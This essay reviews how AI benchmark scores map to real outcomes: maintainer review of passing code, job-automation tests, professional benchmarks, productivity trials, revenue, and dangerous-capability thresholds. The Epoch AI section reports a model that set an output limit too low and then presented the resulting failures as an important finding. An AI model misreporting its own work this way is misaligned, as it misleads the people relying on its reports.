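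After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 human changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but the published margin understates the uncertainty about its size.

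Nearly all of the grader's mistakes were passing changes that should have failed. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejections. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 of them, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid fix for only one of the problems.

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's coding standards, and some broke unrelated code. The most serious rejections were of changes that had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. These failures are worse than untidy code, which a maintainer can ask to have cleaned up, because the benchmark itself is meant to test whether a fix works.

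The mix of problems differed between models:

| Model | Problems passed, out of 95 | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Fewest changes passed the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted than before, but also more that failed to fix the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted, but more rejected only for code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |
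| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Better code quality than Claude Opus 4 |

The discount does change between neighbouring models. Claude Opus 4 passed nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a maintainer would have found about as many changes ready to accept from each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more than Opus 4, and its main advance was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

### Whether acceptance improves more slowly than the score

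METR estimates that acceptance rose 9.6 fewer points a year than the automated score over the whole period, with a standard error of 5.5. The evidence for this slower growth is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In the scikit-learn reviews, acceptance improved faster than the score.

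The 9.6-point difference in yearly growth is also about what we would see if acceptance were a constant share of the test score. The five models passed 56% of the problems on average, and adjusted acceptance was 24 points lower, at 32%, or about 57% of the test score. A straight line through the five test scores rises by about 28 points a year. If acceptance were always 57% of the score, it would rise by about 16 points a year, 12 points less than the test score.

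So the slower gain in points doesn't show that maintainers were accepting a falling share of the passing changes. Five models are too few to rule out such a decline, but multiplying the whole trend by 0.57 would have been roughly accurate over this period.

The gap between test results and judgments of real work may also depend on how people use the agents. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. A firm that gave an agent its coding standards and a round of comments might get much more usable work from the same model, even though the model's benchmark score would be the same.

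The study made review easier for the AI models in some ways. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for. The study also differed from real review because the problems were old and the usual automatic checks on new code were unavailable.

The changes were also small, with human-written fixes averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier study, from August 2025, METR compared automated test results with its own staff's judgment of each change as a whole. That study used 18 tasks and one AI model, and the human-written versions averaged more than 500 lines. METR warns that the two studies aren't strictly comparable. A 500-line change gives a reviewer much more to object to, so a discount measured on short fixes may be too small for larger changes.

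### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own jobs

In February 2026, Anson Ho, lead author on the paper behind the ECI, tried to get AI agents to do his job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he proposed picking tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise as AI improves. He thought this was an underrated way to track AI's effects on actual jobs, because benchmarks all seemed to have the same bottlenecks. The agents failed every task, but he forecast that they would no longer fail all of them by the end of the decade.

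His colleagues have since expanded the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

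*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. On every task, a manager would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision.

The requirements that AI met may have been the easy ones, so the 65% figure also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing these jobs. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Anyone who relied on the report would have been misled, no matter how many other requirements the report met.

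The November round had the same overall result for newer models. Hong reported it on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI tested whether models could do an employee's task unaided, and a model that can't do so can still produce a slide deck or spreadsheet that matches industry standards.

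Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If all tasks counted equally, including the task as a full success would raise the leaders' average from 65% to about 68%.

That difference is small, but it could grow. If testers keep replacing the tasks that AI masters with harder ones, the average may stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. Conversely, if a team keeps the easy tasks, its average can rise even if AI makes no progress on the hard ones.

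The same uncertainty affects Naam's argument about AI research. He reads OpenAI's chart of success on real research tasks as flat in 2026, while benchmark scores rose quickly. If the tasks stayed equally difficult, a flat line would mean that higher scores no longer brought more useful research, which is the most serious kind of changing discount. But the line could also be flat during steady progress if researchers gave each new model harder work.

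### How the standard of success changes the result

Even when the tasks and the models stay the same, the result depends heavily on what people ask about the work. BankerToolBench, released in April 2026, has 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker, which take a person five hours on average. Bankers wrote about 150 criteria for each. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives several results for GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested:

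| Standard | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | Just over half |
| Outputs good enough to be a useful starting point | 16% |
| Tasks on which it met every critical criterion | 2% |
| Outputs ready to send to a client | 0% |

All of these figures fairly describe the same work. The 16% is more relevant to a bank that wants first drafts, and the zero to one that wants to send work out without reading it. The share of criteria met is the most sensitive to small improvements, so it is useful for comparing models, but it is the least related to what a bank would pay for.

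The automated grading seems to have been about as reliable as human grading. An AI grader agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time. A program can apparently apply a detailed list of criteria quite well, but it is harder to determine how valuable a whole piece of work is from the number of criteria it meets.

Results on AA-Briefcase, a June 2026 benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, show a similar gap. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of emails, chat messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that it met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

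The errors also became harder to see as models improved. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, which a reviewer would notice at once. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a person could find only by combining several sources.

Errors that are harder to spot can cancel out the benefit of a higher success rate. In the earlier example of a one-hour report that takes 15 minutes to check, a model that succeeds 30% of the time saves time because it is above the 25% threshold. If a newer model succeeds 40% of the time but its mistakes are so subtle that checking takes 25 minutes, the threshold rises to 42%. Using the newer model then takes slightly longer than doing the work by hand, even though its score is a third higher.

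### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give different pictures

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with that of paid professionals, but suggest very different levels of AI ability. GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. When it came out in September 2025, graders usually preferred GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4.1's software development work to the professionals' work, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

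A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects. Manus, the best agent at launch, produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues gives GPT-5's rate as 1.7%. If that is right, GPT-5 almost never matched professionals on these projects, though it often beat them in the earlier test.

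Much of the difference comes from the kind of work each benchmark tests. One GDPval task is to write a formal report to a police chief about buying new rifles, and language models are good at producing such documents. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, audio and 3D design, where an agent has to operate specialised software and deliver working files. Its projects are also fairly substantial. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average.

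GDPval also leaves out a large part of many jobs. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis criticises it for giving the model every necessary detail in the prompt. An employee usually has to find out which details matter and where they are. This difference may explain why good GDPval results don't carry over to the Epoch AI tasks. It explains less of the contrast with freelance work, since clients often supply a brief too.

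Grading errors can also pull results towards 50%. GDPval's graders choose between two pieces of work, and SemiAnalysis notes that human experts agreed on only 71% of a sample. If each comparison has a right answer and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. An AI model whose work was always worse would then still appear to win about 18% of the comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only about 82%.

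The Remote Labor Index also compares AI work with a professional's, but many of the AI failures are too obvious for judges to disagree much about them. According to the same reader's comment, 36% of the failures involved incomplete or malformed work.

Such failures might disappear quickly once agents get better software. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.

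The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% is an increase from 6 accepted projects to 38. Because 6 is a small number, the first agent might have scored between about 1% and 5% on another set of similar projects, so the true growth could be between threefold and fourteenfold. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

All-or-nothing scoring would still lead us to expect rapid growth from a low level. A discount estimated in October 2025 would have been badly out of date by July 2026. In METR's code reviews, by contrast, a constant share fits the trend reasonably well, perhaps because even the oldest model in the study could already produce some acceptable fixes.

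Newer results for GDPval are harder to interpret. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI measured this gain itself, and the gain means little without the older model's score. It would remove about an eighth of the older model's failures if that model failed half the time, but more than half of them if it failed 10% of the time.

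### Which jobs the tests cover

GDPval's occupations are mostly digital, so the benchmark provides very little evidence about nursing, building or cooking. The Remote Labor Index covers projects that clients can buy online, which leaves out most jobs that depend on knowing one's colleagues or being responsible for something over many months. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single research organisation. Each test may be a good sample of its own kind of work, but no average of their results would represent the whole economy.

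People also disagree about whether a test should represent the economy. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think choosing fields by their share of economic output is a mistake. They argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models, so a test of progress at the frontier should focus on the fields where better AI is worth the most. Their benchmark, from SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law, and omits government and real estate.

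Under30CEO reported that the best score after the benchmark's release in November 2026 was 12%, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task requires searching about 2,000 files for facts about the purchase of a snack company. These results are useful to a private equity firm, but the 12% doesn't measure the share of professional work that AI can do, because the designers chose difficult and valuable tasks.

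The choice of fields should depend on the forecast. Forecasting unemployment requires tasks weighted by the number of people who do them, while Kan and colleagues' selection may be better for forecasting the revenue of AI companies.

### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Tests such as GDPval would be especially valuable if they measured an ability that ordinary benchmarks miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for such an ability in the results that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks, and Zhu counts four as economic: GDPval, two tests of conversational agents, and a test of work on a computer's command line. The main analysis uses the 96 entries (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that have results on all 12 benchmarks.

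Zhu began with factor analysis, a method for explaining a table of scores with a small number of hidden abilities, or factors. If the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability, models' scores on them would rise and fall together in a way that the other eight benchmarks didn't share. Later models do better on almost everything, so Zhu first removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the model's release date. Zhu decided in advance to keep only factors that explained more variation than factors from random data usually do.

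Only one factor passed the rule, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. They did separate from the other benchmarks when Zhu set the analysis to produce three factors, but none of the usual criteria supported using three. With only 96 entries, the rule might also miss a real but modest difference.

Zhu then predicted each model's score on a hidden benchmark from its scores on the other 11, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

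These two results are compatible because a second ability can be too weak to stand out as a factor and still improve predictions a little. However, including it improves predictions only with formulas that add up weighted scores, and makes them worse with decision trees, which sort models through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees made larger errors overall, which is a reason to trust the weighted formulas more, but Zhu's plan hadn't specified which method would decide the matter.

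The extra information doesn't seem to be specifically economic either. Using three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more, on average, than predictions of the four economic ones. A buyer choosing between two models can therefore learn something from separate scores, but a benchmark labelled "economic" isn't necessarily closer to the buyer's own work.

Zhu compares benchmarks only with each other, so the study can't show how much to discount the scores on any of them. These correlations could be exactly the same even if experts would reject half of the work that does well on GDPval. Release dates also account for about half of the variation in the main factor. When a leaderboard mixes models released many months apart, two benchmarks can agree closely just because scores on both rise over time.

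The discount can also change even when measures agree on the order of models. Zhu gives the example of a price index based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks whose problems may have appeared in training data hardly changes the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But it shifts the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6, so the choice of benchmarks makes a large difference to the apparent speed of progress.

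## How productivity and revenue changed as scores rose

Tests of finished work show what an AI system can do alone. To learn how scores map to outcomes, we also need to know what people achieve with successive models. Researchers have measured time saved, output and revenue at various dates since 2022, but they have seldom compared more than two models using the same people and tasks.

### Two trials of experienced programmers

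METR ran its first randomised trial from February to June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

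Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long the tasks actually took, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, even though they misjudged AI's effect.

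AI use was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so programmers who knew when it would help should not have been slowed down. Becker and colleagues list five likely causes of the slowdown, including over-optimism about AI, the size of the projects, the programmers' familiarity with them, and unreliable AI output. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These conditions are unusual, and the result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

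On tasks that allowed AI, the programmers in the trial wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new programmers' time by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much more.

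The main difficulty was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

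The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time saved, but they aren't necessarily a lower bound on value. METR also heard that people choose different tasks when they have agents. If a programmer would never have spent 20 hours on a task, they gain less than 20 hours' worth of value when AI makes it quick.

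Time horizons grew much faster than the measured benefit between the two trials. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis compares a rise in time horizon from about one hour to about five with a change from roughly a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. For the returning programmers, the ratio of time needed with AI to time needed without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, a 31% drop, while the horizon grew about fivefold. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the drop could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, before allowing for the selection problems.

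### Experiments with thirteen models

Two trials with different models give only two points on a curve. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) came closer to measuring the curve by randomly assigning 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. The translators completed 1,800 tasks. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model raised their speed by 12.3% and their earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones.

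*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) has the same main title as the first paper but reports a second experiment, with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a product test. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Experts graded the work out of seven. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of five or more.

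Merali fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time taken against the model's release date. The line falls by 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year. Since e^(−0.083) is 0.92, each year of model progress cuts the time by about 8%. A task that takes 20 minutes with one model would take 18.4 minutes with a model released a year later and 16.9 minutes with one released two years later.

This slope is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but it may overstate progress between models because Merali gives the people without AI a release date of month zero. If the fit includes them, some of the slope comes from the difference between having AI and not having it.

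The slope for computing power is much less certain. A tenfold increase cut the time by about 6%, but if computing power had no effect, a slope at least that far from zero would still appear about 31% of the time. Merali uses this uncertain slope to attribute 56% of the yearly gain to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

Quality followed a different pattern from speed. On analysis and writing tasks, models working alone gained about half a grade for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. With the strongest models, participants handed in worse work than the model produced alone, even though a better grade would have doubled their pay.

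Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work. Participants may also have failed to recognise a good draft, or given the model less of the task than the researchers did. A benchmark that tests the model alone would have shown steady progress here, even though the quality of the finished work didn't change.

The participants used plain chat windows with little access to other tools, which limited what the newer models could do. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, task time fell by 4.8% a year, which was not clearly different from zero, compared with 10.7% a year on the other tasks. The yearly reduction might be very different for someone using a modern agent.

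Merali also extrapolates the 8% a year to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, the gain on each task and labour's share of costs:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The middle number is a 175% rise in output per minute, which Merali projects for the middle of the decade. But Merali says the method uses the share of cost saved, and no firm can save more than 100% of a cost. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 64% less time for the same work. With 0.64 in place of 1.751, the estimate falls from about 20% to 7%. Both estimates use the same experiment, so the choice of unit for the gain affects this forecast more than most of the measurements do.

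### More code than finished software

Studies of ordinary work can follow far more people than a trial, but they mostly count activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted.

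The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in 802 developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, with a jump of about 12% at the start and further gains as people used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two alternative methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

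The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues consider this good evidence that developers did not game the target, but they note that none of it measures the value of the extra code.

Reviewing the code became harder because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The company filled the gap with automated review. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some reassurance, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal rate is little guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

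The study therefore shows a large rise in activity without showing what happened to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Their estimates for people who adopted autocomplete, then interactive agents, then agents that work unattended are:

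| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The same AI tools would seem to have transformed programming if someone measured lines of code, but to have improved it moderately if they measured releases.

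Even these multiples may overstate the effect on total output, because they average each developer's percentage change. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents did raise commits most among the least active quarter of developers, by 217%, compared with 62% among the most active quarter.

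Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from code to releases by human bottlenecks at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two started out equally important at some stage, the output of that stage would be:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

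With human effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by just under 26%, and an unlimited supply raises output by 26%. In that case, a developer's output would level off even as AI's coding scores kept rising, until AI also took over part of the human work.

From mid-2025, more new apps were released in three of four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need longer to find them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

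An estimate from early in the spread of these tools shows a similarly weak link between use and output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the US but had raised developers' code contributions by 3.6%. People would evidently have written much of that code themselves without AI.

### Whether better models caused the gains

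Output and scores rose over the same period, but people also gained experience with the tools, and the tools changed. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They then repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, a month without a new model, and found a jump as large as those after the real releases. Developers were using AI more every month, so the test would show a jump at any date in that period.

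Demirer and colleagues have slightly better evidence that the model itself had an effect. They looked only at people who started using the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its release, so that later adopters couldn't change the average. Claude Code's effect on these users' commits declined and then levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

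Lewis thinks coding agents have changed software engineering a lot but sees no sign of this in the time-horizon chart, where Opus 4.5 was on trend. An ordinary increase in scores may therefore have led to an unusually large increase in use, as we would expect if the model had passed a threshold. But the data on Claude Code end in December 2025, only weeks after the model's release, and initial bursts of activity have faded in the past.

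Lewis offers other explanations. An earlier model might already have been good enough, with products and habits taking months to catch up. Programmers might also have used the first gains to make their work easier rather than faster, in which case time saved would understate the benefit.

### Revenue as the unit

It is hard to choose between lines, commits and releases, which is one reason to use money instead. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad. The price people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much capability it adds. Economic measures also relate directly to things people care about. Hardly anyone knows whether to worry about an ECI of 300, but people would understand a doubling of unemployment without explanation.

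Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) expresses only a hope that an extra ECI point at the frontier might translate into revenue. If it did, revenue would anchor AI scores, as years of education did for children's test scores.

The revenue figures for such a comparison come from You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, who track OpenAI and Anthropic together. Their figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. We can combine them with Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the index rose, which were about 8 points a year until April 2024, 15 after that, and 14 on the more recent estimate:

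ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue = points gained per year / log₁₀(annual growth in revenue)

| Period | Combined revenue, annualised | Growth at an annual rate | ECI points per year | ECI points per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 times | 13 | 27 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 times | 14 | 21 |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5 times | 14 | 16 |

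Each year, a one-point rise in ECI has come with a larger percentage rise in revenue than the year before. If revenue were a fixed exponential function of the index, the last column would be constant. A forecaster would expect 27 more points to multiply revenue by ten using the 2024 rate, but by almost 50 using the 2026 rate.

Even the latest rate is unstable. Combined revenue was reportedly about $55 billion at the end of March 2026, which implies a rate of 13 points per tenfold rise in revenue for the first quarter and about 17 for the following four months. According to You and Bye, the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

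Some of the change comes from accounting. When customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic counts the full price, which gives a higher revenue figure. Anthropic's revenue grew from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July 2026, and so came to make up most of the total.

Delay is a more serious problem for the anchor. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt what already exists. The same index value would then correspond to several different revenues. A constant delay would matter less. The index has risen steadily, so a six-month lag would match each revenue figure to a score about 7 points lower but leave the number of points per tenfold rise in revenue roughly unchanged. However, the delay has probably varied,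 since a chat app is easier to adopt than an agent that changes how a team works.

Competition can also make revenue a worse measure of usefulness. Suppose a model is worth $100 a month to a customer, and a rival sells one worth $90 for $10. The customer gains $80 from the rival's model, so the better one can cost at most $20. If the rival disappeared, the developer of the better model could charge $100 for the same product. Revenue therefore depends partly on a developer's lead over the alternatives, and cheap or free models can make AI much more useful while reducing what anyone earns from it.

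High spending can also come with modest gains in output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending came from developers switching from Cursor, whose costs are not included in these figures. A vendor's revenue could still grow many times faster than its customers' output, at least while those customers are experimenting or expect the benefits to come later.

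Lewis lists further complications, including demand subsidised by developers and deals in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other's purchases. He also notes that revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially while effects on employment remain hard to find, so economic measures can conflict as much as benchmarks do.

You and Bye calculate that if the industry's revenue kept tripling annually, it would match the current world economy in about six years, and they call this very naive. They use the calculation as a test rather than a forecast, since either growth slows within that time or AI will have reshaped the economy. The three-year figure that a reader of Lewis's essay gave for Anthropic implies roughly tenfold growth each year.

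They think revenue growth could well slow. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, passed $1 billion a year in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT, and then only tripled its revenue in 2024. The success of coding agents may be a similar burst of growth. If so, the steep part of the revenue curve comes from one product, and the next 14 ECI points could bring in much less money, or much more if they make some new product possible.

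### Which curves fit the measurements

The evidence favours a rising curve for time saved, although both of METR's trials and Merali's experiment leave its steepness uncertain. The returning programmers in METR's trials worked at 0.84 times their unaided speed in the first trial and 1.22 times in the second, while the best models' horizon went from about one hour to about five. Any rising curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through both points. Three simple ones give very different speeds at a 20-hour horizon:

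| Assumed curve | 1-hour horizon | 5-hour horizon | 20-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain for each extra hour | 0.84 | 1.22 | 2.6 |
| Same percentage gain for each doubling | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.7 |
| No further gain after five hours | 0.84 | 1.22 | 1.2 |

A third measurement could rule out some of these only if it came from comparable people and tasks, and METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 did not. Its 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6 works out to nearly 8% less time per ECI point, while Merali's slope is about 8% per year, or at most 1% per point at the rates of ECI growth that Epoch AI gives.

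The gap between those two slopes could mean that the benefits of AI had started to accelerate, but it could equally come from the difference in tasks. The pilot's programming problem suits agents, while Merali's office tasks were short and done in a chat window. The models and the software around them had also changed between the two studies.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving people the same tasks with old and new models, using each model in a plain chat window and in a current agent. If old models saved almost as much time as new ones in the agent, most of the recent gains would be due to the tools. If they didn't, the slope between models would be a fair estimate of what higher scores are worth on those tasks.

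## What test scores show about dangerous capabilities

Researchers can measure how much time a model saves programmers by giving it to them and timing their work. They can't measure danger this way, because they can't let volunteers try to start an epidemic. They have to rely on tests that stop short of real harm, so it is much harder to check what a score implies about real-world consequences.

AI developers have to take that step anyway. Several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have safety policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to precautions such as tighter security or restricted access. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. These thresholds describe what people could do with a model, but much of the evidence before release consists of test scores, so someone has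 to judge which scores correspond to the threshold. That requires only one point on the mapping, but nobody can safely measure that point.

### Why failing a test can show more than passing it

Suppose a test is easy enough that any model able to do the real task would pass it. A model that fails the test then can't do the task, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model can. Someone who can't name the parts of an engine probably can't rebuild one, but neither can many people who know the names.

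How much a pass or a fail shows depends on how many harmless models pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could do the real task, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 99% of the time:

| | 30% of models without the ability pass | 95% of models without the ability pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the new model fails the test | 56% | 4% |
| Chance that it has the ability if it fails | 0.4% | 5% |
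| Chance that it has the ability if it passes | 45% | 21% |

In the first case, the model will probably fail the test, since more than half of such models do, and a failure almost removes the concern. In the second, the model will almost certainly pass, which raises the developer's estimate only from 20% to 21%.

A test can move from the first case to the second even if its questions stay the same. As models get better at answering questions in general, more models that lack the dangerous ability also pass. Once nearly every model passes, developers can no longer use the test to argue that their models are safe, but a pass is still only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

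A failure is also less reassuring if the testers didn't elicit the model's best performance, or if the model could improve later. Epoch AI points out that results from tests before release aren't an upper limit on a model's ability if it can learn from repeated attempts. Epoch tests for this kind of learning with a long board game, and models have so far shown little if any.

### Written tests of biology

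The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model gets the mark only if it picks every correct statement and no others. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on this and three other biology tests for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They include Reflection AI's own model, Beam:

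| Test | Reference score for human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology, questions without images | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

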